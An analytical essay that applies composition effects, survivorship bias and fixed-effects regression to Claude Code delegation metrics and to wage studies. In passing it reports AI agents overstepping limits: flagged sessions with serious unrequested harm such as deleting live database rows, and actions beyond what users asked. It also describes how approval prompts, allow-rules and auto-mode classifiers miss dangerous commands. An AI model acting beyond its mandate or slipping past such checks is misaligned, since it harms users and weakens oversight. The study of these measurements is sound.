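Claude Code's user base has changed, and so has the work people bring to it. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that the number of users had doubled since January. It also published two delegation metrics that depend heavily on who those users are: how long Claude works before it stops, and how often people let it act without approving each step.

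### The longest turns

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the user base was doubling.

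Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth even though new models came out during those months. If better models were the only cause, each release should have produced a jump. The company suggests that heavy users came to trust Claude and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. It suggests the later fall came from a larger, more varied user base and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. It also thinks user growth explains why most of the lower percentiles hardly moved, because newcomers are less likely to give Claude full latitude.

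A smooth line is weaker evidence against new models being the cause than it looks, because people don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out. A gradual change in the user base would also produce a smooth line. Suppose a group of heavy users makes 0.5% of all turns, 10% of their turns last more than 45 minutes, and nobody else's do. Then 0.05% of all turns exceed 45 minutes. If the group grows to 1% of turns and nobody works any differently, the share rises to 0.1% and the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes.

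Newcomers can lower the percentile in the same way. Suppose 0.1% of long-standing users' turns exceed 45 minutes, so that 45 minutes is their 99.9th percentile, but only 0.02% of newcomers' turns do. If the two groups make equal numbers of turns, the share of all turns above 45 minutes is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.02% = 0.06%

The 99.9th percentile must now be shorter than 45 minutes. How much shorter depends on how common slightly shorter turns are. If 0.16% of long-standing users' turns and 0.04% of newcomers' turns exceed 35 minutes, then 0.1% of all turns do. The percentile has then dropped by ten minutes, even though the long-standing users still let Claude run for as long as they did before.

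When the number of users doubles, newcomers may account for less than half of the turns, because people who have just signed up may use the product less. If newcomers made only a fifth of the turns, 0.084% of all turns would exceed 45 minutes and the percentile would fall much less. Anthropic's explanation for the decline is therefore plausible, but the published figures can't show how much of the decline came from newcomers and how much from the end of the holidays.

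Later figures from another company have a similar problem. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* tracked the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn duration for two models in the spring of 2026. For Opus 4.6, it stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For the newer Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Jellyfish attributes this to users exploring a new model and gaining trust in it. But the people with the longest jobs may have switched first, in which case the figure would fall as everyone else followed. These durations include idle time, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

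### Auto-approval among experienced users

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Because the increase was gradual, Anthropic thinks it reflects trust building steadily, but adds that some users may have been changing the default to suit a preference they already had.

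Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input.

Both findings compare people at different points in their use of the product, and the people at 750 sessions are only some of those who started. Suppose 100 people sign up. Eighty of them are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, and 20 are bold and auto-approve 60%. The average at the start is

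(80 × 10% + 20 × 60%) / 100 = 20%

Now suppose that only 10 of the cautious users and 15 of the bold ones ever reach 750 sessions:

(10 × 10% + 15 × 60%) / 25 = 40%

This rise matches the real one, though none of the 100 people has changed. The rise would also look gradual if the cautious users dropped out one by one. The rise in interruptions could have the same cause, if people who watch Claude closely are more likely to keep using it.

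### How uneven the departures would have to be

In this example, 12.5% of the cautious users and 75% of the bold ones reach 750 sessions, so a bold user is six times as likely to get there. With less uneven departures, the rise is much smaller:

| Cautious users who remain | Bold users who remain | Auto-approve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| 60 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 22% |
| 40 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 24% |
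| 20 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 31% |
| 10 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 40% |

Ordinary rates of quitting wouldn't produce the last row. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites tracking data on more than 120,000 workers in which 82% of those who used AI in one quarter still used it in the next. At that rate, about two thirds would still be using it after half a year. That average can hide large differences between cautious and bold people, but 12.5% is far below two thirds.

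However, users can be missing from the end of the curve without having quit. Anthropic's chart, published on February 18, 2026, covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025. They had at most 152 days to reach 750 sessions, which required about five a day. A satisfied user who ran two a day could have reached only about 300. Very heavy use also seems rare in the same tracking data, where only about 2% of AI users reached a level consistently embedded in their work. If bold users run many more sessions than cautious ones, a sixfold difference in who reaches 750 is easier to believe.

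How much users differ in their rates of auto-approval also matters. Because auto-approval is a setting, some people may leave it on all the time and others may never use it. If 80 users never auto-approve and 20 always do, the average again starts at 20%, but it rises to 40% if 30 of the first group and all 20 of the second stay to the end. For that to happen, users who always auto-approve need to be only 2.7 times as likely to stay as those who never do.

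Departures and slow use could therefore explain a substantial part of the curve, but they could explain all of it only if users differed extremely. Anthropic could test this by checking how often the people who reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50. A rate of 40% would mean that experience hadn't changed them, while a rate of 20% would mean that the whole rise took place within the same people.

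### Giving each user their own baseline

User fixed effects extend this check to any number of users and periods. The method is a regression that gives each user their own baseline, so that only changes within the same user count:

y_it = α_i + βx_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the share of sessions that user i auto-approves in period t. x_it measures experience, and in the simplest version it is 0 for a user's early sessions and 1 for their later ones. The fixed effect α_i is the user's baseline and contains everything about them that stays the same, such as their attitude to risk. β is the change in the auto-approved share associated with experience, and ε_it is whatever else affects the user in that period.

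There is no need to estimate thousands of baselines. Averaging the equation over each user's own periods gives

ȳ_i = α_i + βx̄_i + ε̄_i

and subtracting this from the first equation gives

y_it − ȳ_i = β(x_it − x̄_i) + (ε_it − ε̄_i)

The baseline drops out because it is the same in every period, so the analyst can estimate β by regressing each user's deviations from their own average rate on their deviations from their average experience.

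Among the 100 invented users, the 10 cautious ones who remain auto-approve 10% of sessions in both periods, and the 15 bold ones who remain auto-approve 60% in both, so none of them deviate from their own averages. The 75 who drop out have only one period each, which equals their own average, so they don't affect the estimate. The estimate of β is therefore zero, while a regression without baselines would have given 20 percentage points.

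The method also finds real changes. Suppose that everyone who remains becomes slightly bolder and auto-approves five percentage points more of their later sessions:

| | Early rate | Later rate | Own average | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cautious users who remain | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | −2.5, +2.5 |
| 15 bold users who remain | 60% | 65% | 62.5% | −2.5, +2.5 |
| All users present | 20% | 45% | | |

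The pooled rate rises by 25 points. Everyone's deviations in experience are −0.5 and +0.5, so β equals each person's change, which is 5 points. The other 20 points come from which users dropped out.

An analyst can treat long turns similarly by measuring the share of each user's turns that exceed 45 minutes. A percentile of all turns wouldn't work here because it isn't specific to any one user. In the earlier example, the share stayed at 0.1% for long-standing users, so fixed effects would show no change.

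Fixed effects remove only what stays constant about a user, so their rate can still rise because they start giving the agent different tasks.

### Wages over the business cycle

Labor economists had the same problem with wages. National statistics since the 1960s had shown that average real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) barely responded to recessions. Economists built several theories to explain this, and some proposed that employers insure their workers against bad years by keeping pay steady.

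Solon, Barsky and Parker (1994), in *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages*, used a survey that interviewed the same Americans every year and found that individual workers' wages responded to recessions. The national average hid this because low-skill workers lose more of their working hours in a recession, so they count for less in the average when pay is under pressure.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people earn $30 an hour and 100 earn $10. In a recession, everyone's wage falls by 3%, and ten of the lower-paid workers lose their jobs. The average wage of those still employed is $19.91, less than half a percent below the original $20. In principle, the bias could also go the other way, because construction and heavy manufacturing pay well and cut many jobs in recessions.

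Shin and Solon (2006), in *New Evidence on Real Wage Cyclicality within Employer-Employee Matches*, set out the regression that most of these studies use. In outline, it is

change in log wage = β × change in unemployment rate + trend + experience + error

Each observation is the change in one person's wage from one year to the next. Anything constant about the person, such as their schooling or talent, affects both years' wages equally and drops out in the subtraction. Subtracting each user's average works the same way, and with two periods the two methods give the same answer.

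For men observed from 1967 to 1987, Solon, Barsky and Parker estimated β at −0.0140, meaning that real wage growth was about 1.4 points lower when unemployment rose by an extra percentage point. The estimate was 1.24 points among men who stayed with the same employer, so the effect didn't come only from people who changed jobs. The same regression on Parker's published yearly figures gives about 0.5 points for women.

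The clearest example is 1975, when unemployment rose from 5.6% to 8.5%. Men's wage growth in the survey was about five percentage points lower than in 1974, yet the national wage series, which had fallen in 1974, rose. In the 1992 working paper, Solon and colleagues concluded that theories designed to explain steady wages may be unnecessary, because wages weren't steady. A safety team that tries to explain a rise in its users' trust could be making the opposite mistake, explaining a change that didn't happen in individual users.

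The finding about individuals has held up fairly well. Using a different survey, of men who were teenagers or in their early twenties in 1979, Shin and Solon estimated 1.37 points, and 1.13 for those who kept the same employer and had no other job. But the explanation for why the average conceals it now faces a serious challenge.

Cline, Rich and Tracy (2026), in *How Important Are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?*, used survey data from the 1980s to 2022. When unemployment fell by one point relative to its estimated natural rate, individual wage growth rose by 0.60 percentage points on average, while growth in the official average wage rose by only 0.25 points. To decompose the difference, they calculated an average wage from the survey data, and its growth rose by 0.36 points. About 95% of the remaining gap with individual wage growth came from the way an average wage weights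 the people who stay employed, and hardly any came from workers entering or leaving employment or changing their hours.

Suppose one worker earns $10 an hour and another earns $30. The first gets a 10% raise and the second gets 2%. The average of the two raises is 6%, but the average wage rises only 4%, from $20 to $20.80, because each percentage point of the higher earner's raise counts three times as much. In the data, low earners' wages respond most to the business cycle, but they count least in the average wage.

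Cline and colleagues argue that the earlier study attributed too much to composition because it grouped workers only by sex and weighted everyone in each group equally. They also find a much larger composition effect when they measure the business cycle by the change in unemployment, as the earlier study did, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in method and period. Neither side disputes that individual wages move more than the average.

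The pooled rise in a delegation metric can differ from the average rise within users even if nobody joins or leaves, because the two figures can weight users differently. A share of all actions gives heavy users more weight, while a simple average over users counts everyone equally. The two would therefore differ if heavy users became bolder and light users didn't. Analysts should use the same weights for both figures before calling the difference a composition effect.

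*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to be reviewed by another person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few very active contributors produced the gap, and that the typical contributor's AI-written code got as much review as anyone else's.

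### Studies that follow the same developers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind for AI coding tools. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing when each developer used Claude Code or the similar tool Cursor.

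The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To check whether a changing workforce had caused this, He and colleagues looked at the 246 developers who were active throughout the study. Their output had risen to 2.3 times its earlier level, so the changing workforce had apparently held the average down slightly.

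That still doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The developers who started using it early were already far more productive than the others, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. He and colleagues therefore used developer fixed effects to compare each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They kept the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 started using AI and 113 never did. Those 113 helped to show how output would have changed without AI. On this comparison, output was about 42% higher in months when a developer used AI.

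The result depends on how the analyst adjusts for calendar time. The 42% comes from a model whose only adjustment for time is a step at the date of the announcement. Adjusting for each month separately, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, lowers the estimate to 22%. Two newer methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The ordinary regression can compare developers who start later with those who started early, whose output is still rising. The newer methods use only developers who haven't started yet as the comparison group. He and colleagues think the newer methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they accept that its size is uncertain.

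They also tracked the effect by time since adoption, an approach similar to that of Anthropic's curve. Output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. Each developer is compared with their own baseline, so the rise can't come merely from productive people staying. But only developers who had started by July 2025 could reach nine months by the end of the study. If early starters gain more from AI than late ones, the curve will overstate what nine months would do for everyone.

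He and colleagues also describe a study by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), which followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft and compared each person's weeks with one another. Engineers produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Stable differences between engineers can't explain this, but deadlines could, if they lead someone to write more code and use AI more in the same week.

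These two studies measure output, not delegation. Sarkar (2025), cited by Anthropic, is more relevant because it finds that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by an agent. This is consistent with the auto-approve curve, but it compares different developers, so on its own it doesn't show whether a given person accepts more code as they gain experience.

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviews took over. But among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. Comparing within a month removes the effect of anything that changes across the whole company at once, including a decision to let people review less, so the second result alone could wrongly suggest that oversight had held steady.

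### Users whose histories are missing or misleading

Users who appear in only one period contribute nothing to a fixed-effects estimate, so the method needs repeated observations of the same people, which many usage studies don't collect. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. That sample is good for describing sessions but poorly suited to following people over time. A company that wants to use fixed effects should choose a random sample of users and keep all of their sessions. Even then, the result describes only users who stayed long enough to be compared. He and colleagues had to leave out 238 of their 802 developers, about 30%.

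For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often use a logit model, which estimates how experience changes the odds that a user has auto-approval switched on. With fixed effects, the estimate uses only users whose outcome varies. If someone always auto-approves, a high enough baseline fits their record perfectly for any value of β, so the record contains no information about β.

Suppose that out of 100 users, 70 never auto-approve, 20 always do, 8 start as they gain experience and 2 stop. The number who auto-approve rises from 22 to 28. The logit model uses only the ten who switched and estimates that experience multiplies the odds by 8/2, or four. A reader could easily mistake this for a dramatic change, though the other 90 users did nothing different. The analyst also has to use conditional logit, because with only two periods an ordinary logit with a separate intercept for each user would give 16.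 A linear regression with fixed effects keeps all 100 users and gives an increase of six percentage points, which is easier to interpret.

Departures can bias even a comparison of users with themselves. Fixed effects correct for cautious people being more likely to leave, but not for people leaving because their view of the agent changed. Suppose 100 users all start by auto-approving 20% of sessions. Half grow more confident and go up to 30%. The other half have a bad experience and would go down to 10%, but stop using the product instead. The fixed-effects estimate will be a ten-point rise, although the average change in willingness among all 100 is zero. Comparing the last few weeks of those who left with the same weeks of those who stayed can reveal some of this bias, if people become more cautious before they leave.

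An account also isn't always one person. If a team shares a login and a new colleague turns on auto-approval, an experienced user appears to have become bolder. Someone who opens a second account looks like a newcomer with unusually settled habits. Even the software company's careful records had similar gaps. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Another 87 developers had written one before their first recorded use.

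The problem is worse for software that reaches Claude through the API. Anthropic can't measure how long that software's users have been using an agent. It could give each customer a fixed effect, but a customer may be a company with thousands of users. If that company opens its support agent to a new group of staff, the fixed effect stays the same even though the users have changed.

Finally, tenure, calendar time and joining date overlap. A user's tenure in months is the current month minus the month they joined, so anyone who knows two of the three can work out the third. Consider these invented auto-approve rates:

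| | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in October | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Joined in November | | 22% | 24% |
| Joined in December | | | 24% |

Two explanations fit every number in the table. The first is that everyone auto-approves two points more each month because the product is improving, and experience makes no difference. The second is that each month of experience adds two points, and each new group of users starts out two points higher than the last. Fixed effects can't distinguish between them, because a separate baseline for each user allows for any difference between the groups.

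Anthropic measures tenure in sessions, which breaks the exact link between tenure and join date, since two people who joined on the same day may have completed 50 sessions and 750. But people choose how often to use an agent, and that choice may depend on how much they already trust it. He and colleagues similarly treat their measure of accumulated use as showing only an association, because productive developers also accumulate use faster.

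They were even less successful at separating the effect of new models from other changes over time. Their regression seemed to show jumps in output after three model releases, so they added an invented release in August 2025, a month without a real one. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

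## Approval rates in Claude Code and the requests that reach a person

The auto-approve rate, which is higher among experienced users, doesn't measure how people respond when Claude Code does ask. Another delegation metric, the approval rate, is the share of requests that people accept. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which are requests to run a command or edit a file, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work.

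Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, and the 39% as a sign that they look harder at other requests. This is plausible, but Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. Rejecting a plan also isn't much like rejecting a command. Users do it by choosing "No, keep planning" and can then say what they want changed, so some of the 39% are probably requests for a revised plan.

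Survey evidence gives the reflex explanation some support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they check an agent's code and its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. These habits are self-reported, but they suggest that someone can be strict about code and still be lax about approval prompts.

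### The requests that are left

An approval rate depends on which requests the user still sees. Imagine a developer who gets 1,000 prompts in a month, of which 970 are routine and 30 are risky. She approves all the routine ones and rejects all the risky ones, so her approval rate is 97% and her judgement is perfect. Then she writes an allow-rule, a setting that lets certain commands run without a prompt:

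| | Routine prompts, all approved | Risky prompts, all rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 970 | 30 | 97% |
| Rule removes 870 routine prompts | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Broader rule also removes 25 risky prompts | 100 | 5 | 95% |

The narrow rule lowers her approval rate by 20 points, though she judges every request as before. The broader rule returns the rate almost to its original level, but 25 risky commands now run without anyone checking them. A safety team that watched only the approval rate would worry about the narrow rule instead of the broader, riskier one.

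A developer who rejects 3% of prompts at random would also have a 97% approval rate. Under the narrow rule, his rate would stay at about 97%, while hers would fall to 77%.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a broad allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any code in a language such as Python, which is almost the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. The 97% therefore describes only the requests that still reach a person under these settings.

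*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, gave the approval rate as 93%, so the share of prompts that users rejected has since more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the rate would also have risen to 97% if 41 of every 70 requests that they would have rejected had stopped reaching them. A better model could have proposed fewer bad commands, or broad rules could have hidden more of them from users. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference or say whether it calculated both figures in the same way.

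According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, Claude Code stopped asking about some read-only commands in April 2026, and gained a tool that suggests allow-rules for other common ones. Both changes remove prompts that nearly everyone would approve, which should have lowered the approval rate.

OpenAI's figures show how an approval rate depends on which actions are counted. In its coding agent Codex, most actions run inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent doesn't need permission, and a second agent can review requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which the reviewer sees 720 and denies seven. The approval rate is 99.0% if only reviewed actions are counted and 99.93% if all actions are.

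Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a similar classifier in the coding tool Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. This rate is four times that of OpenAI's reviewer, but the two rates can't be used to compare strictness because each reviewer judges only the actions that its own product's rules and sandbox pass on.

### Manual sessions and auto-mode sessions

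A related problem affects Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the sessions that users approved by hand and 2.4% of those that auto mode's classifier reviewed. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" means at least 7, which is as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database.

Anthropic mentions no adjustment for task, user or model. The task matters most, because people seem to keep their riskiest work for manual approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who prefers auto mode but switches to checking each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Another engineer, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but turns it off when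 Claude reviews colleagues' code. Two engineers are weak evidence about other users, but Anthropic also recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

This sorting could in principle produce the whole gap. Suppose serious harm appears in 12% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and 1% of the others, whichever mode they use. If 48% of the manual sessions and 13% of the auto-mode sessions touch live systems, the rates are

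manual: 0.48 × 12% + 0.52 × 1% = 6.3%

auto mode: 0.13 × 12% + 0.87 × 1% = 2.4%

The mix would have to differ a lot for this to happen. Anthropic also says the gap held at every severity level it tested, and lesser harms don't require access to a live system. So task choice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but comparing within each type of task would show how much it does explain.

The two groups also differed in who could be in them. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan did not get auto mode until the third week of May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), so none of their earlier sessions could be in the auto-mode group.

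Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Session length could bias the result the other way. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping, so each session may contain more actions that could cause harm. Auto mode's advantage per action would then be larger than the published figures suggest.

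Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise adopters, auto-mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This again compares people who chose different settings, and the auto-mode users, like the early adopters that He and colleagues studied, may have been more productive to begin with.

### Who remains in manual mode

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who still started in manual mode after that included Enterprise customers, people who paid through the API and people who used Claude through another company's cloud, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. Anyone who had already chosen a different default could keep it. Later versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, so manual mode remains mainly for people who select it and organisations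 with special restrictions.

This will probably change the approval rate even if no user changes. Suppose 80 users approve 99% of prompts and 20 careful users approve 89%, and all of them see the same number. Together they approve 97%. If 72 of the first group and ten of the careful users move to auto mode, the remaining 18 approve

(8 × 99% + 10 × 89%) / 18 = 93.4%

Claude Code's design encourages this sorting. When it asks about a shell command in manual mode, one option is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". People who choose it approve that command and then mostly stop seeing prompts, while people who reject the command stay in the manual group.

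The effect on the rate of harm is harder to predict. The people who stay in manual mode may be more careful, but they may also be doing more dangerous work. The auto-mode group, meanwhile, gains many people who never chose a mode. An autumn comparison of the two groups would therefore differ from the one in May and June even if the classifier and the users' judgement stayed the same.

The change of default makes a better comparison possible. Anthropic could take people who used the Pro, Max or Team plans both before and after August 14, count harm in all their sessions regardless of mode, and compare the change with the change among Enterprise users, whose default changed later. Because Anthropic set the default by plan, users' own preferences for a mode wouldn't bias the comparison. The result could still mislead if something else changed on only some of the plans in the same weeks.

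### Showing every tester a dangerous command

Anthropic's other main piece of evidence avoids the sorting problem by fixing the request in advance. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands:

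| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same commands, so neither could have had an easier mix. A fixed test like this needs no reweighting, even if the analyst hasn't recorded every relevant difference between tasks.

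The test wasn't realistic, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found that people adjust how closely they check an agent to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. If so, the testers would have caught more in a codebase they cared about. But high stakes don't reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, for six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers did.

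The commands may also have been easier for the classifier than real ones. In Anthropic's earlier post, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The 52 actions can't be used to measure how well people catch such actions, because Anthropic found some of them by looking for actions that an employee had denied. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care.

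People had a much higher catch rate in another set test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. More than a third of the actions in Yan's test exceeded the user's request, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary prompts. People probably pay more attention when bad requests are common, so the catch rate in a set test depends on the mix of good and bad requests the researcher chose.

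Yan's study also shows that the set of prompts can change even when the actions are fixed. Some participants wrote rules in advance and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so the groups' approval rates per prompt would have covered different requests. Yan instead counted how many of the seven excessive actions each group blocked. The participants with rules blocked only about 40%, mostly because they wrote rules requiring the agent to ask them and then approved the actions when asked.

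Anthropic was assessing its own product and chose which results to publish. Outside companies ran some of its other tests, which involved deliberate attacks on the agent, but Anthropic commissioned them. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of approving prompts but wanted more independent confirmation that auto mode stops malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Outsiders could repeat the tester study fairly easily, but only Anthropic has the records needed to adjust the comparison of real sessions.

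### The fall from 17% to 5%

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic concludes that people did worse as sessions got longer. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests the late commands weren't harder to recognise than the early ones.

The flat rate doesn't show whether the testers were alike. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it early and those who saw it late were different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them. If attentive testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 3%, the overall catch rate falls from 17% to 5% when the share of attentive testers drops from 64% to 9%, even if nobody gets tired.

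Such a large change in who was left seems unlikely, and people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times, so fatigue probably explains at least part of the fall. To measure the effect of fatigue, the vendor could decide at random, before each session, whether the dangerous command will come after ten prompts or after 60, and give every tester enough work to get past 60. The early and late groups would then differ only by chance in their mix of attentive and hasty people. The results would still have to include testers who quit before their dangerous command appeared, because leaving them out would again let the mix change between early and late prompts.

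## One usage log with two explanations: new users or riskier choices by existing users

If a company gives a new safeguard to all its users at once, without a randomized test, its safety team has to judge the effect from the usage log. So far, the example log has recorded only tasks. When we take users into account, the same task figures could come from new users or from riskier choices by existing users.

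In the first month, 100 people take 1,000 actions each, 980 for coding and 20 for customer email. In the second month, the log has 200,000 actions, half from the same 100 people and half from newcomers. As before, the share of actions that are irreversible falls from 0.5% to 0.4% for coding and from 20% to 18% for email. The second-month rates are the same for both groups.

In version A, the continuing users keep their 98/2 mix of coding and email, and the newcomers have a 90/10 mix. Version B swaps the two mixes:

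| | First month | A: continuing users | A: new users | B: continuing users | B: new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding actions | 98,000 | 98,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| Email actions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Irreversible actions | 890 | 752 | 2,160 | 2,160 | 752 |
| Irreversible share | 0.89% | 0.75% | 2.16% | 2.16% | 0.75% |

Both versions add up to 188,000 coding actions, 12,000 email actions and a total share of 1.46%, so an analyst with only the task table can't tell them apart. But in version A the continuing users' share fell from 0.89% to 0.75%, while in version B it rose to 2.16% because they handed over five times as much email work as the month before.

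Many other versions fit too. Suppose an outside researcher has two separate tables, one showing actions by task and the other showing that continuing users made half of them. Those users could have made anywhere from none to all of the 12,000 email actions, so email could be anything from 0% to 12% of their work. If w is that fraction, their irreversible share is

0.4% + w × 17.6%

which lies between 0.40% and 2.51%. It exceeds the original 0.89% as soon as w passes about 2.8%. The two tables therefore don't even show whether the continuing users' share went up or down. The researcher needs a single table that counts actions by task and user group together.

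### Each method on both versions

The table shows the change that each method reports, in percentage points:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | +0.566 | +0.566 |
| Fixed-mix share, first month's mix | −0.138 | −0.138 |
| Kitagawa's mix effect | +0.742 | +0.742 |
| Kitagawa's rate effect | −0.176 | −0.176 |
| User fixed effects | −0.138 | +1.270 |
| A baseline for each user-and-task pair | −0.138 | −0.165 |

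The first four rows use only the task table, so they must be the same in both versions. User fixed effects compare people with their own earlier record, so they leave out newcomers and clearly show the difference between the versions.

The last row is the one most likely to mislead a careful analyst. It gives each person one baseline for coding and another for email, so it compares their emails only with their own earlier emails. This looks like the most thorough method in the table because it accounts for both who is acting and what they are doing. Yet in version B it shows a fall, just after the continuing users have moved a large amount of work to the riskier task. (The two figures in that row differ slightly because the regression gives more weight to pairs with many actions in both months, and version B has more email.)

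The method can miss even more when people delegate a task for the first time. Suppose only 20 of the 100 people had the agent handle email in the first month, but all 100 did in the second. The other 80 have no email baseline, so the regression drops their email actions. Letting an agent write to customers for the first time is probably a bigger step than letting it write a few more emails, but it doesn't affect the estimate.

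### Splitting the total by continuing and new users

We can split the total by user group just as Kitagawa's formula splits it by task. The method comes from economics, where Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, wanted to know how much of an industry's productivity growth came from firms that survived, firms that opened and firms that closed. Let S_C, S_N and S_D be the irreversible shares of continuing, new and departing users, with a prime for the second month. Let n′ be the new users' fraction of the second month's actions, and d the departing users' fraction of the first month's. Then

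S = S_C + d(S_D − S_C)

S′ = S_C′ + n′(S_N′ − S_C′)

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

S′ − S = (S_C′ − S_C) + n′(S_N′ − S_C′) + d(S_C − S_D)

The first term is how much the total would have changed if nobody had joined or left. The second is how much the newcomers raise or lower the second month's total. The third does the same for the people who left. Nobody left in the example log, so the third term is zero:

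version A: −0.138 + 0.5 × (2.160 − 0.752) = −0.138 + 0.704 = +0.566

version B: +1.270 + 0.5 × (0.752 − 2.160) = +1.270 − 0.704 = +0.566

As an example of the third term, suppose that a fifth of the first month's actions came from programmers who never delegated email and then stopped using the agent. Of their actions, 0.5% were irreversible, compared with 0.988% of everyone else's. Their departure therefore raises the overall share of irreversible actions by 0.2 × (0.988 − 0.5), or 0.098 points. If the second month is the same as in version A, the three terms are −0.236, +0.704 and +0.098, and the total is still +0.566.

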